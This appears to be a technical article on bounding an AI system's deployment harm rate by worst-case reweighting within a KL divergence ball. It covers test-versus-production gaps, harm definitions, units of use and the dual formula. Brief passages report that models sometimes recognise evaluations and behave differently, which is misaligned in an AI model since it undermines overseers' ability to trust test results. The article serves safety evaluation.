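# Bounding an AI system's harm rate in deployment by worst-case reweighting within a KL divergence ball

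## Why an evaluation's harm rate may not hold in deployment, and what a worst-case bound offers

Evaluators usually test a language model's safety by running it on a set of prompts and having a person or another model mark each response as harmful or harmless. They then publish the share of harmful responses. Anyone deciding whether to release the model needs to know the share of responses that will be harmful in deployment, which may differ because users seldom send the same mix of requests that the evaluators wrote or collected.

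One remedy, from operations research and economics, is to consider every mix of requests within a fixed statistical distance of the test mix and report the highest harm rate among them as a cautious estimate. The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The evaluator needs to know only a limit on how far users' requests depart from the test mix.

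### The same harm on a test and in production

OpenAI has published both test and production rates of disallowed responses for several of its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares rates in real ChatGPT traffic with results on Challenging Prompts, a test made up of user prompts that had drawn bad responses in the past. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed responses about violence 16.9% of the time on the test. In production, the rate for the same category was 13.7 per 100,000 responses, lower by a factor of more than 1,200.

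That gap is unsurprising, since OpenAI picked the prompts for their difficulty. But the test also underestimated some harms. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% on the test and 11.4 per 100,000 in production. For extremism, all four models in the comparison scored 0.0% on the test, while their production rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. A zero on a short test means little by itself, because a few thousand prompts taken straight from ChatGPT traffic would most likely also have missed a harm that occurs 11 times in 100,000. These prompts, however, had caused failures before, so a zero suggests that this model now fails on different prompts.

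The test also did not reliably show whether a harm was becoming more or less common in production. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on Challenging Prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in production. In 13 cases, a category's production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, and the test score changed in the same direction in 7 of them. Three of the other six cases were for extremism, where the test score stayed at zero throughout.

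Williams and colleagues give three reasons why test results can differ from production rates. Test suites may be too narrow, test designers often deliberately choose an unrepresentative sample of possible inputs, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Reweighting the test prompts can correct for an unrepresentative mix, but not for kinds of prompt missing from the test or changes in behaviour caused by the test itself.

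### Distributions, likelihood ratios and KL divergence

Evaluation prompts come from the *reference distribution*, P, and the prompts that the system meets in real use come from the *deployment distribution*, Q. The system's *harm rate* under either distribution is the probability that a prompt drawn from it gets a response that meets the stated definition of harm.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a general-purpose assistant answers 20,000 prompts, and the grader marks 20 responses as harmful. Ignoring sampling error, the harm rate under P is 0.1%. A fifth of the prompts are about medication, and most of the harmful responses are to those prompts. Suppose medication questions are twice as common in deployment.

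| Prompt group | Prompts | Harmful responses | Harm rate | Share under P | Share under Q | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 4,000 | 16 | 0.4% | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Everything else | 16,000 | 4 | 0.025% | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Total | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | |

The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is an item's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. If the model's harm rate within each group stays the same, its harm rate under Q is 0.4 × 0.4% + 0.6 × 0.025% = 0.175%, which is 75% higher than under P even though the model has not changed.

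KL divergence condenses the difference between the two mixes into one number. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. For the two groups in the table,

KL(Q||P) = 0.4 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.75 = 0.277 − 0.173 ≈ 0.105 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its size reflects how quickly someone reading prompts from an unlabelled log could work out whether they came from Q or from P. If they came from Q, each prompt adds 0.105 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of Q, so after about 44 prompts the odds have typically moved by a factor of 100.

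The calculation above counts only the shift between the two groups, so if the questions within each group also change, say from painkillers to insulin, the divergence between the full distributions is larger than 0.105.

KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, since it depends on the direction of the comparison. Swapping the roles gives

KL(P||Q) = 0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.092 nats.

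The two values are close here, but one can be finite while the other is infinite. If users never asked about medication, Q would put all its weight on the other group, and KL(Q||P) would be ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. If instead the evaluation contained no medication prompts and users did ask about medication, the likelihood ratio for that group would divide by zero and KL(Q||P) would be infinite. A limit on KL(Q||P) can therefore admit deployments that lack some of the prompts the evaluators tested, but it excludes any deployment with prompts they could never have drawn.

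### Replacing one assumed distribution with a set

The general method is called *distributionally robust optimisation*. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the study of decisions under uncertainty when the probability distribution is itself uncertain. The analyst specifies an *ambiguity set*, a family of distributions consistent with what is known, and judges each decision by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

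A simple ambiguity set might come from the belief that medication questions will make up between 10% and 40% of use and that nothing else will change. The harm rates of the distributions in this set run from 0.0625% to 0.175%, so someone who held this belief would report 0.175%. A *KL ball* can be defined without naming groups of prompts. It contains every distribution Q for which KL(Q||P) is at most a chosen number ρ, the *radius*, and the *worst-case harm rate* is the highest harm rate of any distribution in the ball. A radius of 0.105 is just large enough for the ball to contain the deployment mix in the table. The ball also contains less natural mixes, including ones in which the prompts that produced the 20 harmful responses become much more common while the other prompts keep their relative proportions. The worst-case harm rate is therefore well above 0.175%, and it can be computed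 from a formula with one unknown.

Most work on language models uses worst-case reweighting for training. An inner search looks for the distribution on which the current model does worst, and an outer search looks for the model that does best against it. WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), gives extra weight to the attack prompts on which a model has the highest loss, on the grounds that a plain average underemphasises rare and serious failures. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same principle to training on people's preferences between responses, with a different measure of distance between distributions, and tests whether two small open models then do better on unfamiliar data.

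An evaluator assessing a finished model only has to do the inner search. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) treat the model as fixed, as a third-party reviewer would, and estimate its loss under the worst shift of a specified kind. They note that earlier research had concentrated on training against the worst case and had paid little attention to estimating it accurately.

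The radius ρ needs more justification in an assessment than in training. In training, a developer can try several values and keep whichever gives the best model on held-out data, without asking whether the ball contains the real deployment distribution Q. In an assessment, the claim is that the harm rate in deployment is no higher than the worst-case rate, and this may be false if Q lies outside the ball.

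### What the method originally protected against

The KL version was developed in economics. Engineers working on robust control had long designed systems to perform acceptably even when their models were somewhat wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) applied this idea to a decision maker who has one model of the economy and doubts it. The decision maker considers alternative models that finite data could hardly distinguish from the original, and imagines a malevolent opponent choosing among them. A limit on relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, restricts how far the opponent's choice can be from the original model.

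Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, trace the use of KL balls for worst-case expectations to Hansen and Sargent's *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001). Breuer and Csiszár studied finance, where a bank's risk figures depend on an estimated distribution of market movements. They proposed measuring the danger of a wrong estimate by the largest expected loss over a ball around the estimated distribution, and acknowledged that the analyst has to choose the radius by hand. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, studied the same problem in portfolio risk, credit risk and hedging. They wanted to cover mistakes in a model's basic assumptions as well as in its estimated parameters, and showed that a simulation of the baseline model can also give the worst-case error with very little extra computation.

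*Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2013) deals with decisions such as inventory orders, where the planner knows the possible outcomes but has only estimates of their probabilities. It shows that sets defined by KL and related divergences arise naturally as confidence sets for those probabilities.

Much of the earlier work assumed a finite list of outcomes. Hu and Hong's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* extended the treatment to any distribution, discrete or continuous. They found that if losses have a heavy upper tail, so that extreme values are not rare enough, the worst-case expectation is infinite however small the radius. This problem doesn't arise when the harm score is either 0 or 1. They also proved that the decision that minimises the probability of a bad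 event under the reference distribution also minimises its worst-case probability over the KL ball. So if two models face the same evaluation and the same radius, and the worst case is free to put extra weight on the harmful responses themselves, the model with the lower measured harm rate also has the lower worst-case harm rate. Under these conditions the bound cannot change how models rank, so its use is in comparing one model with an absolute limit.

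Hansen and Sargent's cloud of models and Ben-Tal and colleagues' confidence sets both get their plausibility from data about the process the decision maker cares about, and the sets can shrink as those data accumulate. A safety evaluation differs because its test prompts are generally not a sample of users' requests. Collecting 200,000 test prompts instead of 20,000 would make the estimate of the harm rate under P more precise but would not bring P closer to Q. Statistical indistinguishability doesn't help set the radius either, because a few dozen logged prompts would reveal the difference between the two mixes in the table. Hu and Hong conceded that there may be no practical guideline for setting the radius, and choosing one is harder here than in their setting.

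### Three responses to a mismatch

An evaluator who knows the deployment mix doesn't need a worst-case bound. They can multiply each test result by its likelihood ratio and take the average. In the example, the 16 harmful responses about medication count double and the other 4 count three quarters each, which gives 35 in 20,000, or 0.175%. But the evaluator must usually estimate the likelihood ratio, and before release that estimate may rest on little more than traffic from an older product.

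Evaluators can reduce the mismatch directly by collecting prompts that better represent deployment. OpenAI's researchers do this by replaying recent production conversations through a new model, but only those who hold such conversations can use this method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older chatbots in 2023 and 2024. They had newer OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. For three recent models, the resulting rates of bad behaviour were within roughly a factor of three of the production rates on average. WildChat contains little agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and errors for behaviour tied to such work were about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

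In some fields, evaluators can't get better data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically force loan applicants to change their spending habits to test a credit model. Even prompts from last month's traffic become outdated, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because new applications, new tools, world events and the season all change what people ask. Better prompts bring the evaluator's reference distribution closer to Q, but a bound still has to cover the remaining gap.

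The worst-case bound is for when the mix is unknown but the evaluator is willing to assume a limit on how far it has moved. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) compare it with simple reweighting in a small experiment in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*. They took a model that predicts a wine's quality as a range of scores, set the width of the range using white wines, and applied it to reds, aiming for ranges that contained the true score 90% of the time. The ranges fell short of 90% with no correction, and also after reweighting, because the estimated likelihood ratios were imperfect. Ranges based on the KL worst case contained the true score well over 90% of the time, but they were extremely wide.

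Gui and colleagues set their radius from an estimate of the actual divergence between red and white wines. Their result shows that a KL bound can be too loose to act on even when the radius is well informed. A bound on a harm rate is guaranteed to hold if the real deployment distribution lies inside the ball, which is more likely with a large radius. But a larger radius also raises the worst-case harm rate, and the bound can support a release only if that rate falls below the decision maker's limit. The decision maker therefore needs to know when a single radius can meet both requirements for harms as rare as those OpenAI found in production.

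## Stating the claim: the harm, the unit of use and the reference distribution

A KL bound is the claim that, for every deployment distribution Q with KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ, the harm rate under Q is at most B. Before anyone can compute B or argue about ρ, the evaluator must define harm and a single use of the system, and state how the evaluation prompts were sampled. Two evaluators who make different choices can correctly publish different values of B for the same model.

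Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar point about attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke bad behaviour that succeed. They treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, whose meaning depends on the success criterion, the distribution of requests, the test conditions and how the testers combine repeated attempts. A larger sample makes each estimate more precise but can't make two rates comparable if they estimate different things.

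### What counts as harm

Many tests count a response as harmful whenever the model complies with a "harmful" prompt, which works only if complying would really be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts that earlier researchers had written to violate large AI providers' usage policies. Several asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

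Harm has no universal definition. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that even AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. An evaluator therefore needs a written policy, and even then experts will apply it differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated responses to users in distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The five developers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also described agreement between raters as hard to achieve. Because raters disagree this much, the "harm" in a bound means harm according to a particular rule for settling disputed cases, and the evaluator should publish that rule. Mistakes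 in applying the rule are grading errors, which are a separate issue.

The definition also has to deal with severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, 14 of them with a principled reason for the levels. A bound on a harm rate has the same weakness, since a careless remark about dosage and detailed help with a killing each count as one harmful response. An evaluator can compute a separate bound for the most severe harms, but it will rest on fewer observed failures.

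Finally, the evaluator has to say which system produced the responses. OpenAI ran the safety benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the product's additional safeguards, to see the model's underlying behaviour. A bound computed from such a test applies to the model alone, not to the safeguarded product people use, and reweighting the prompts doesn't correct for the difference.

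### The unit of use

A harm rate is the number of harmful cases divided by the total number of cases, where a case may be a response, a conversation, a user or an agent run. OpenAI's estimates of how often sensitive subjects come up differ by unit. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These estimates measure how often such conversations occur, not how often the responses are bad, but a harm rate can change with the unit in the same way.

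Converting a harm rate from one unit of use to another requires knowing how the harmful responses cluster. Suppose 0.135% of responses are harmful and every conversation contains 20 responses. If no conversation contains more than one harmful response, 2.7% of conversations contain one. If the harmful responses fill whole conversations, only 0.135% of conversations contain any.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a published case in which the unit is ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of bad responses. If one bad response was enough to fail a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur regards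 the missing figure as the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses.

If a prompt draws a harmful response with probability p, it will do so at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that this is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. Counting any success in many tries makes sense when testing a model against a determined attacker. OpenAI does this when it tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. The resulting figure doesn't estimate the share of harmful responses in ordinary use.

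For agents, the natural unit is usually the whole run. Williams and colleagues note that a run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation, such as files. A call that changes a file can affect later calls, so the calls are not separate trials. Kaur similarly counts a hundred probes by a human expert as one trial when the expert chooses each probe in light of the last answer.

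The unit also affects the radius. If a conversation consisted of 20 prompts drawn independently, the divergence between whole conversations would be 20 times the divergence between single prompts. The shift towards medication questions, which was 0.105 nats per prompt, would be 2.1 nats per conversation. Real conversations tend to stay on one subject, which can make the multiple much smaller, but a radius is still hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the unit.

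### Why an adversarial benchmark is a poor reference distribution

The reference distribution P is the distribution the evaluation prompts were drawn from. For a benchmark that experts wrote by hand, that distribution is hard to specify. The evaluator could define P as uniform over the prompts on the list, but then KL(Q||P) is infinite if even one user sends a prompt that isn't on it. The evaluator could instead treat the list as a sample of what such experts might have written, but nobody knows how far that distribution is from real traffic.

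Even with a well-defined P, an adversarial benchmark tends to be too far from ordinary use. Imagine one in which 99% of prompts are attempts at misuse and 1% are everyday requests, and a deployment in which those shares are reversed. The divergence between the two mixes is

KL(Q||P) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats.

Suppose 5% of responses under the benchmark distribution P are harmful. Restricting P to those responses gives a distribution whose KL divergence from P is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. If the deployment distribution is at least that far from P, any KL ball around P that contains it also contains a distribution in which every response is harmful, so the bound is 100%.

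Common safety benchmarks differ sharply from everyday use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A neural measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. Beyer and colleagues add that the usual sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, mostly short, repetitive, in English and limited to a single message.

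Kaur notes that this comparison covers only ordinary traffic. An adversarial benchmark may closely resemble what real attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check it against. Similarity scores also don't convert into nats, so they can't be used to set the radius of the KL ball.

Kaur also argues that a clean test result places no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test and deployment distributions. All the harm might come from prompts that the test almost never draws but users send constantly. A limit on KL divergence is one such link. If those prompts had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P, a deployment consisting only of them would have a KL divergence from P of at least ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, so a ball with any smaller radius would exclude it.

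Yu and colleagues propose a simpler correction that multiplies the failure rate in each category by the category's share of real queries. Their example uses four categories of harmful request and Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model failed to refuse between 2% and 19% of the test prompts, depending on the category, which is a ninefold range. The categories' shares of queries in WildChat varied more than a hundredfold, from 0.05% for self-harm to about 5.9% for the most common of the four. So in this example the mix of requests affects the overall harm rate more than differences in the model's behaviour do. But the correction assumes that benchmark prompts in a category are about as hard to handle safely as real ones, which is doubtful when benchmark designers chose the prompts for difficulty.

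### Sampling from traffic

A random sample of recent traffic avoids most of these problems, because the evaluator knows how the prompts were drawn and can expect the deployment to be fairly close to the sample. Williams and colleagues chose user messages uniformly at random from eligible ChatGPT conversations. They used each conversation up to and including the chosen message as the prompt, discarded the rest and had the new model write the next response. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in production 92% of the time, whereas Challenging Prompts did so in only 7 of the same 13 cases.

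Realistic prompts also make the model less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations.

The claim should list the limits of the traffic sample. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, API and coding-agent traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Their P is the distribution of the remaining traffic. A company that wanted a bound for its business customers would need a different reference distribution or a good argument that P is adequate for them.

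Random sampling also yields few of the prompts most likely to cause harm. An evaluator can collect ten times as many of these as a uniform sample would contain and give each a tenth of the weight. P stays the same, and the estimate for that group becomes more precise. This works only if the extra prompts come from the same traffic, so a tester can't invent them.

### The example evaluation

The medication example had only two groups, which is too coarse for studying rare harms, so the remaining calculations use a second invented evaluation, also with 20,000 prompts. Each prompt is a user message drawn at random from recent traffic to an earlier version of a general-purpose assistant, together with the conversation that preceded it. The new version, running with its normal settings and safeguards, gives one response to each prompt. The unit of use is a single response, which is harmful if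 it breaches a written policy on serious harm to the user or to others.

| Prompt group | Prompts | Share of P | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 14,000 | 70% | 1 | 0.007% |
| Coding | 4,000 | 20% | 1 | 0.025% |
| Health and legal | 1,400 | 7% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Personal crisis | 400 | 2% | 8 | 2% |
| Attempted misuse | 200 | 1% | 10 | 5% |
| Total | 20,000 | 100% | 27 | 0.135% |

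Personal crisis and attempted misuse make up 3% of the prompts but account for 18 of the 27 harmful responses, which a total alone would not show. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found something similar in tests of capability in *The Flaw of Averages*. When they removed some of the overrepresented material, overall accuracy shifted on benchmarks where models performed unevenly across subjects and stayed fairly stable on the others.

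Because the sample comes from traffic, a realistic change in use can move the distribution only a short distance from P. If personal-crisis prompts doubled to 4% of use and the other groups shrank in proportion, the divergence of the new mix of groups from the old one would be 0.04 ln 2 + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98), or about 0.008 nats. The harm rate would rise from 0.135% to 0.173%.

### Each prompt's own harm probability

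A chatbot's responses are normally partly random, so the same prompt can get a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. Each prompt x therefore has its own harm probability, h(x), and the harm rate under P is the average of h(x) over prompts drawn from P. One response per prompt is enough to estimate that average, but not how h varies across prompts.

The 27 harmful responses in the example could come from 27 prompts that always fail, or from 2,700 prompts that each fail 1% of the time, with the other 17,300 never failing. The expected harm rate is 0.135% in both cases. But if users sent only the worst prompts, every response would be harmful in the first case, while no change in the mix of these prompts could raise the harm rate above 1% in the second.

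The average success rate can also stay the same while individual prompts' probabilities of success change. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses from two Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful requests under 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But as randomness increased, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An evaluation should therefore use the same settings as the product.

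Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful output a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no wording designed to bypass the models' safeguards. They first took one "greedy" answer per request, built by always picking the model's most probable next word or word fragment. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request with ordinary randomness. A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

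| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, most requests that looked safe after one answer had a small chance of a harmful one. The 74.0% is not a harm rate, because a request with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of safe requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can be wrong, and an error too rare to matter with one answer per request could matter a good deal with 10,000.

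Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for most evaluations, so they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 50 times as likely to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one fiftieth. With k sampled answers y₁, …, y_k, the estimate is

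h(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ harm(yᵢ) × p_original(yᵢ | x) / p_altered(yᵢ | x),

where harm(yᵢ) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The weights are likelihood ratios again, applied to responses instead of prompts. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

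Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, as different users might, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but some changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The 19% is the most extreme of 25 results, and one in a million is too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. But Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the same request also rose, from 1 in 5,000 with the original wording to 45% with the worst.

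These were all harmful requests from a benchmark, each a single message, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering. We don't yet know how harm probabilities vary across ordinary traffic, and Angell and colleagues name estimating them on realistic prompts as a valuable next step. If wording matters as much there, the harm rate in the example could change even if all five groups kept the same share of use.

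## Computing the worst-case harm rate

Once the claim is stated, the evaluator can compute the worst-case harm rate, B. For now, we ignore sampling error and treat the example's measured rate of 0.135% as the exact harm rate under P. With an illustrative radius of 0.1 nats, B is about 4.1%, or 30 times the measured rate.

To find the worst-case harm rate, the evaluator must search over every allowed reweighting of the 20,000 items, but algebra reduces this to a search for a single unknown number.

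### Writing the problem in likelihood ratios

Call a prompt together with its response an *item*, and let its *loss* L be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Most of the derivation also works for other losses, such as a severity score. Write E_P for an average under P, and r for an item's likelihood ratio. Any average under Q is then a weighted average under P:

E_Q[L] = E_P[rL] and KL(Q||P) = E_Q[ln r] = E_P[r ln r].

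Choosing a distribution Q therefore means choosing a weight r for each item, and the problem becomes

maximise E_P[rL] subject to E_P[r] = 1, r ≥ 0 and E_P[r ln r] ≤ ρ.

In the example, every item starts with a weight r of 1. The worst case is the reweighting that gives the 27 harmful items as much total weight as possible while keeping the average weight at 1 and the average of r ln r at or below 0.1.

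Hu and Hong use the same change of variables and point out that it makes the problem convex. Because r ln r curves upwards, any blend of two permitted sets of weights is also permitted. The harm rate is a linear function of the weights, so if no small permitted change to a set of weights raises the harm rate, no other permitted set gives a higher one.

### From a limit on divergence to a price

The next step replaces the limit on divergence with a price. For any λ above 0, the *Lagrangian* is

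E_P[rL] − λ(E_P[r ln r] − ρ).

The opponent may now use any amount of divergence, but the Lagrangian subtracts λ for each nat above ρ and adds λ for each nat below it. For weights within the original limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the harm rate. Its maximum over all weights is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case harm rate for any λ ≥ 0.

The maximum comes from *exponential tilting*, which reweights each item in proportion to the exponential of its loss divided by λ:

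Q_λ(item) = P(item) × exp(L/λ) / E_P[exp(L/λ)].

To see why, take the logarithm of this definition, solve for L and average under an arbitrary distribution Q. The result is

E_Q[L] − λ KL(Q||P) = λ ln E_P[exp(L/λ)] − λ KL(Q||Q_λ).

The left side is the harm rate minus the cost of the divergence. On the right, only the last term depends on Q, and the opponent does best by making that divergence zero, which means choosing Q = Q_λ. Adding back the λρ from the Lagrangian gives an upper bound for each λ, and the lowest of these bounds is

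B = min over λ > 0 of { λ ln E_P[exp(L/λ)] + λρ }.

This is the *dual* of the original problem. It has one unknown, however many items there are.

It remains to check that the lowest upper bound equals the worst-case harm rate. The slope of the expression in braces with respect to λ is ρ − KL(Q_λ||P). At the minimum the slope is zero, so the tilted distribution Q_λ lies exactly ρ nats from P. It therefore belongs to the ball, and putting KL(Q_λ||P) = ρ into the identity above shows that its harm rate is B. (If the radius is very large, the slope never reaches zero and the bound is 100%, as explained below.)

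For the example at ρ = 0.1, the dual has these values:

| λ | λ ln E_P[exp(L/λ)] | λρ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.3% | 1.0% | 35.3% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.29 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Every row gives a valid upper bound, so stopping the search early can only make the bound higher than necessary. The best λ is also the rate at which the bound rises with the radius, so increasing the radius from 0.10 to 0.11 nats would add about 0.29 percentage points to the bound.

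In double-precision arithmetic, exp(L/λ) overflows once L/λ exceeds about 709. The usual fix is to subtract the largest loss from every L before taking exponentials and add it back at the end, which leaves the result unchanged.

Breuer and Csiszár arrive at the tilted distribution from the reverse direction, by finding the distribution closest to P among all those with a given average loss. So in the example, no distribution with a harm rate of 4.1% is closer to P than the worst case in the ball.

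Every distribution in a KL ball around P, including the worst case, gives zero probability to items that have zero probability under P. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, demonstrate this with a disaster that has zero probability under the reference distribution. Raising the disaster's loss from 50 to 1,000 did not change the worst case over the KL ball.

An evaluator may want to add other restrictions, such as a limit on the share of one kind of prompt. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (Kocuk, 2020) shows how to write the KL limit in a form that commercial optimisation software accepts directly. Such software can also handle additional linear restrictions.

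### Entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk

The first term of the dual, λ ln E_P[exp(L/λ)], is the *entropic risk* of the loss. By the identity above, it is the largest expected loss the opponent can achieve, after subtracting a penalty of λ for each nat of divergence from P. When λ is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent close to P, so the entropic risk is close to the average loss under P. As λ approaches zero, the entropic risk approaches the largest possible loss.

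Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, identify this quantity with the exponential premium in insurance, where 1/λ measures the insurer's aversion to risk. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) studies the sample version of this quantity as an objective for training models.

Minimising the whole dual expression over λ gives the *entropic value-at-risk*, which Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced as a measure of financial risk. It comes from Chernoff's inequality, which limits the probability of a large loss. For every λ above 0, the probability under P that the loss is at least a is no more than exp(−a/λ) × E_P[exp(L/λ)]. Setting this limit equal to a chosen probability α and solving for a gives

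a = λ ln E_P[exp(L/λ)] + λ ln(1/α).

The entropic value-at-risk at level α is the smallest a over all λ. If α = exp(−ρ), then ln(1/α) = ρ and the formula is the same as the dual. The entropic value-at-risk, a threshold for rare losses under one distribution, is therefore also the worst average loss over a ball of distributions. Hu and Hong prove a matching result for optimisation problems.

Papers define the level in two ways. Ganguly and Křetínský define it as exp(−ρ), so a radius ρ of 0.1 gives a level of 0.905. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler define it as 1 − exp(−ρ), which gives 0.095 for the same radius.

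Hu and Hong suggest that the correspondence can help evaluators choose a radius, since people have more experience with probability levels than with nats. The customary 5% level corresponds to 3.0 nats, which gives a worst-case harm rate of about 56% in the example. But that 5% concerns how often large losses occur under P and is unrelated to how far users' requests might be from the evaluation prompts, so it gives an evaluator no reason to choose 3.0 nats.

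Two properties of entropic value-at-risk are more useful here. First, the bound for the sum of two losses is never more than the sum of their separate bounds. An evaluator who has published separate bounds for harm to users and to other people can therefore add them to get a valid, if looser, bound for both together. Second, Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that, for losses that are never negative, multiplying the radius by a factor above 1 multiplies the bound by at most that factor. For example, if the bound is 4.1% at 0.1 nats, it is at most 8.2% at 0.2 nats, where the exact figure is 6.7%.

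### The formula for a yes-or-no harm

When every loss is either 0 or 1, tilting gives all harmful items one weight and all harmless items another. Let p be the harm rate under P and q the harm rate after reweighting. The weight of a harmful item is q/p, that of a harmless item is (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the condition that the distribution lies ρ nats from P becomes

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ, with q above p.

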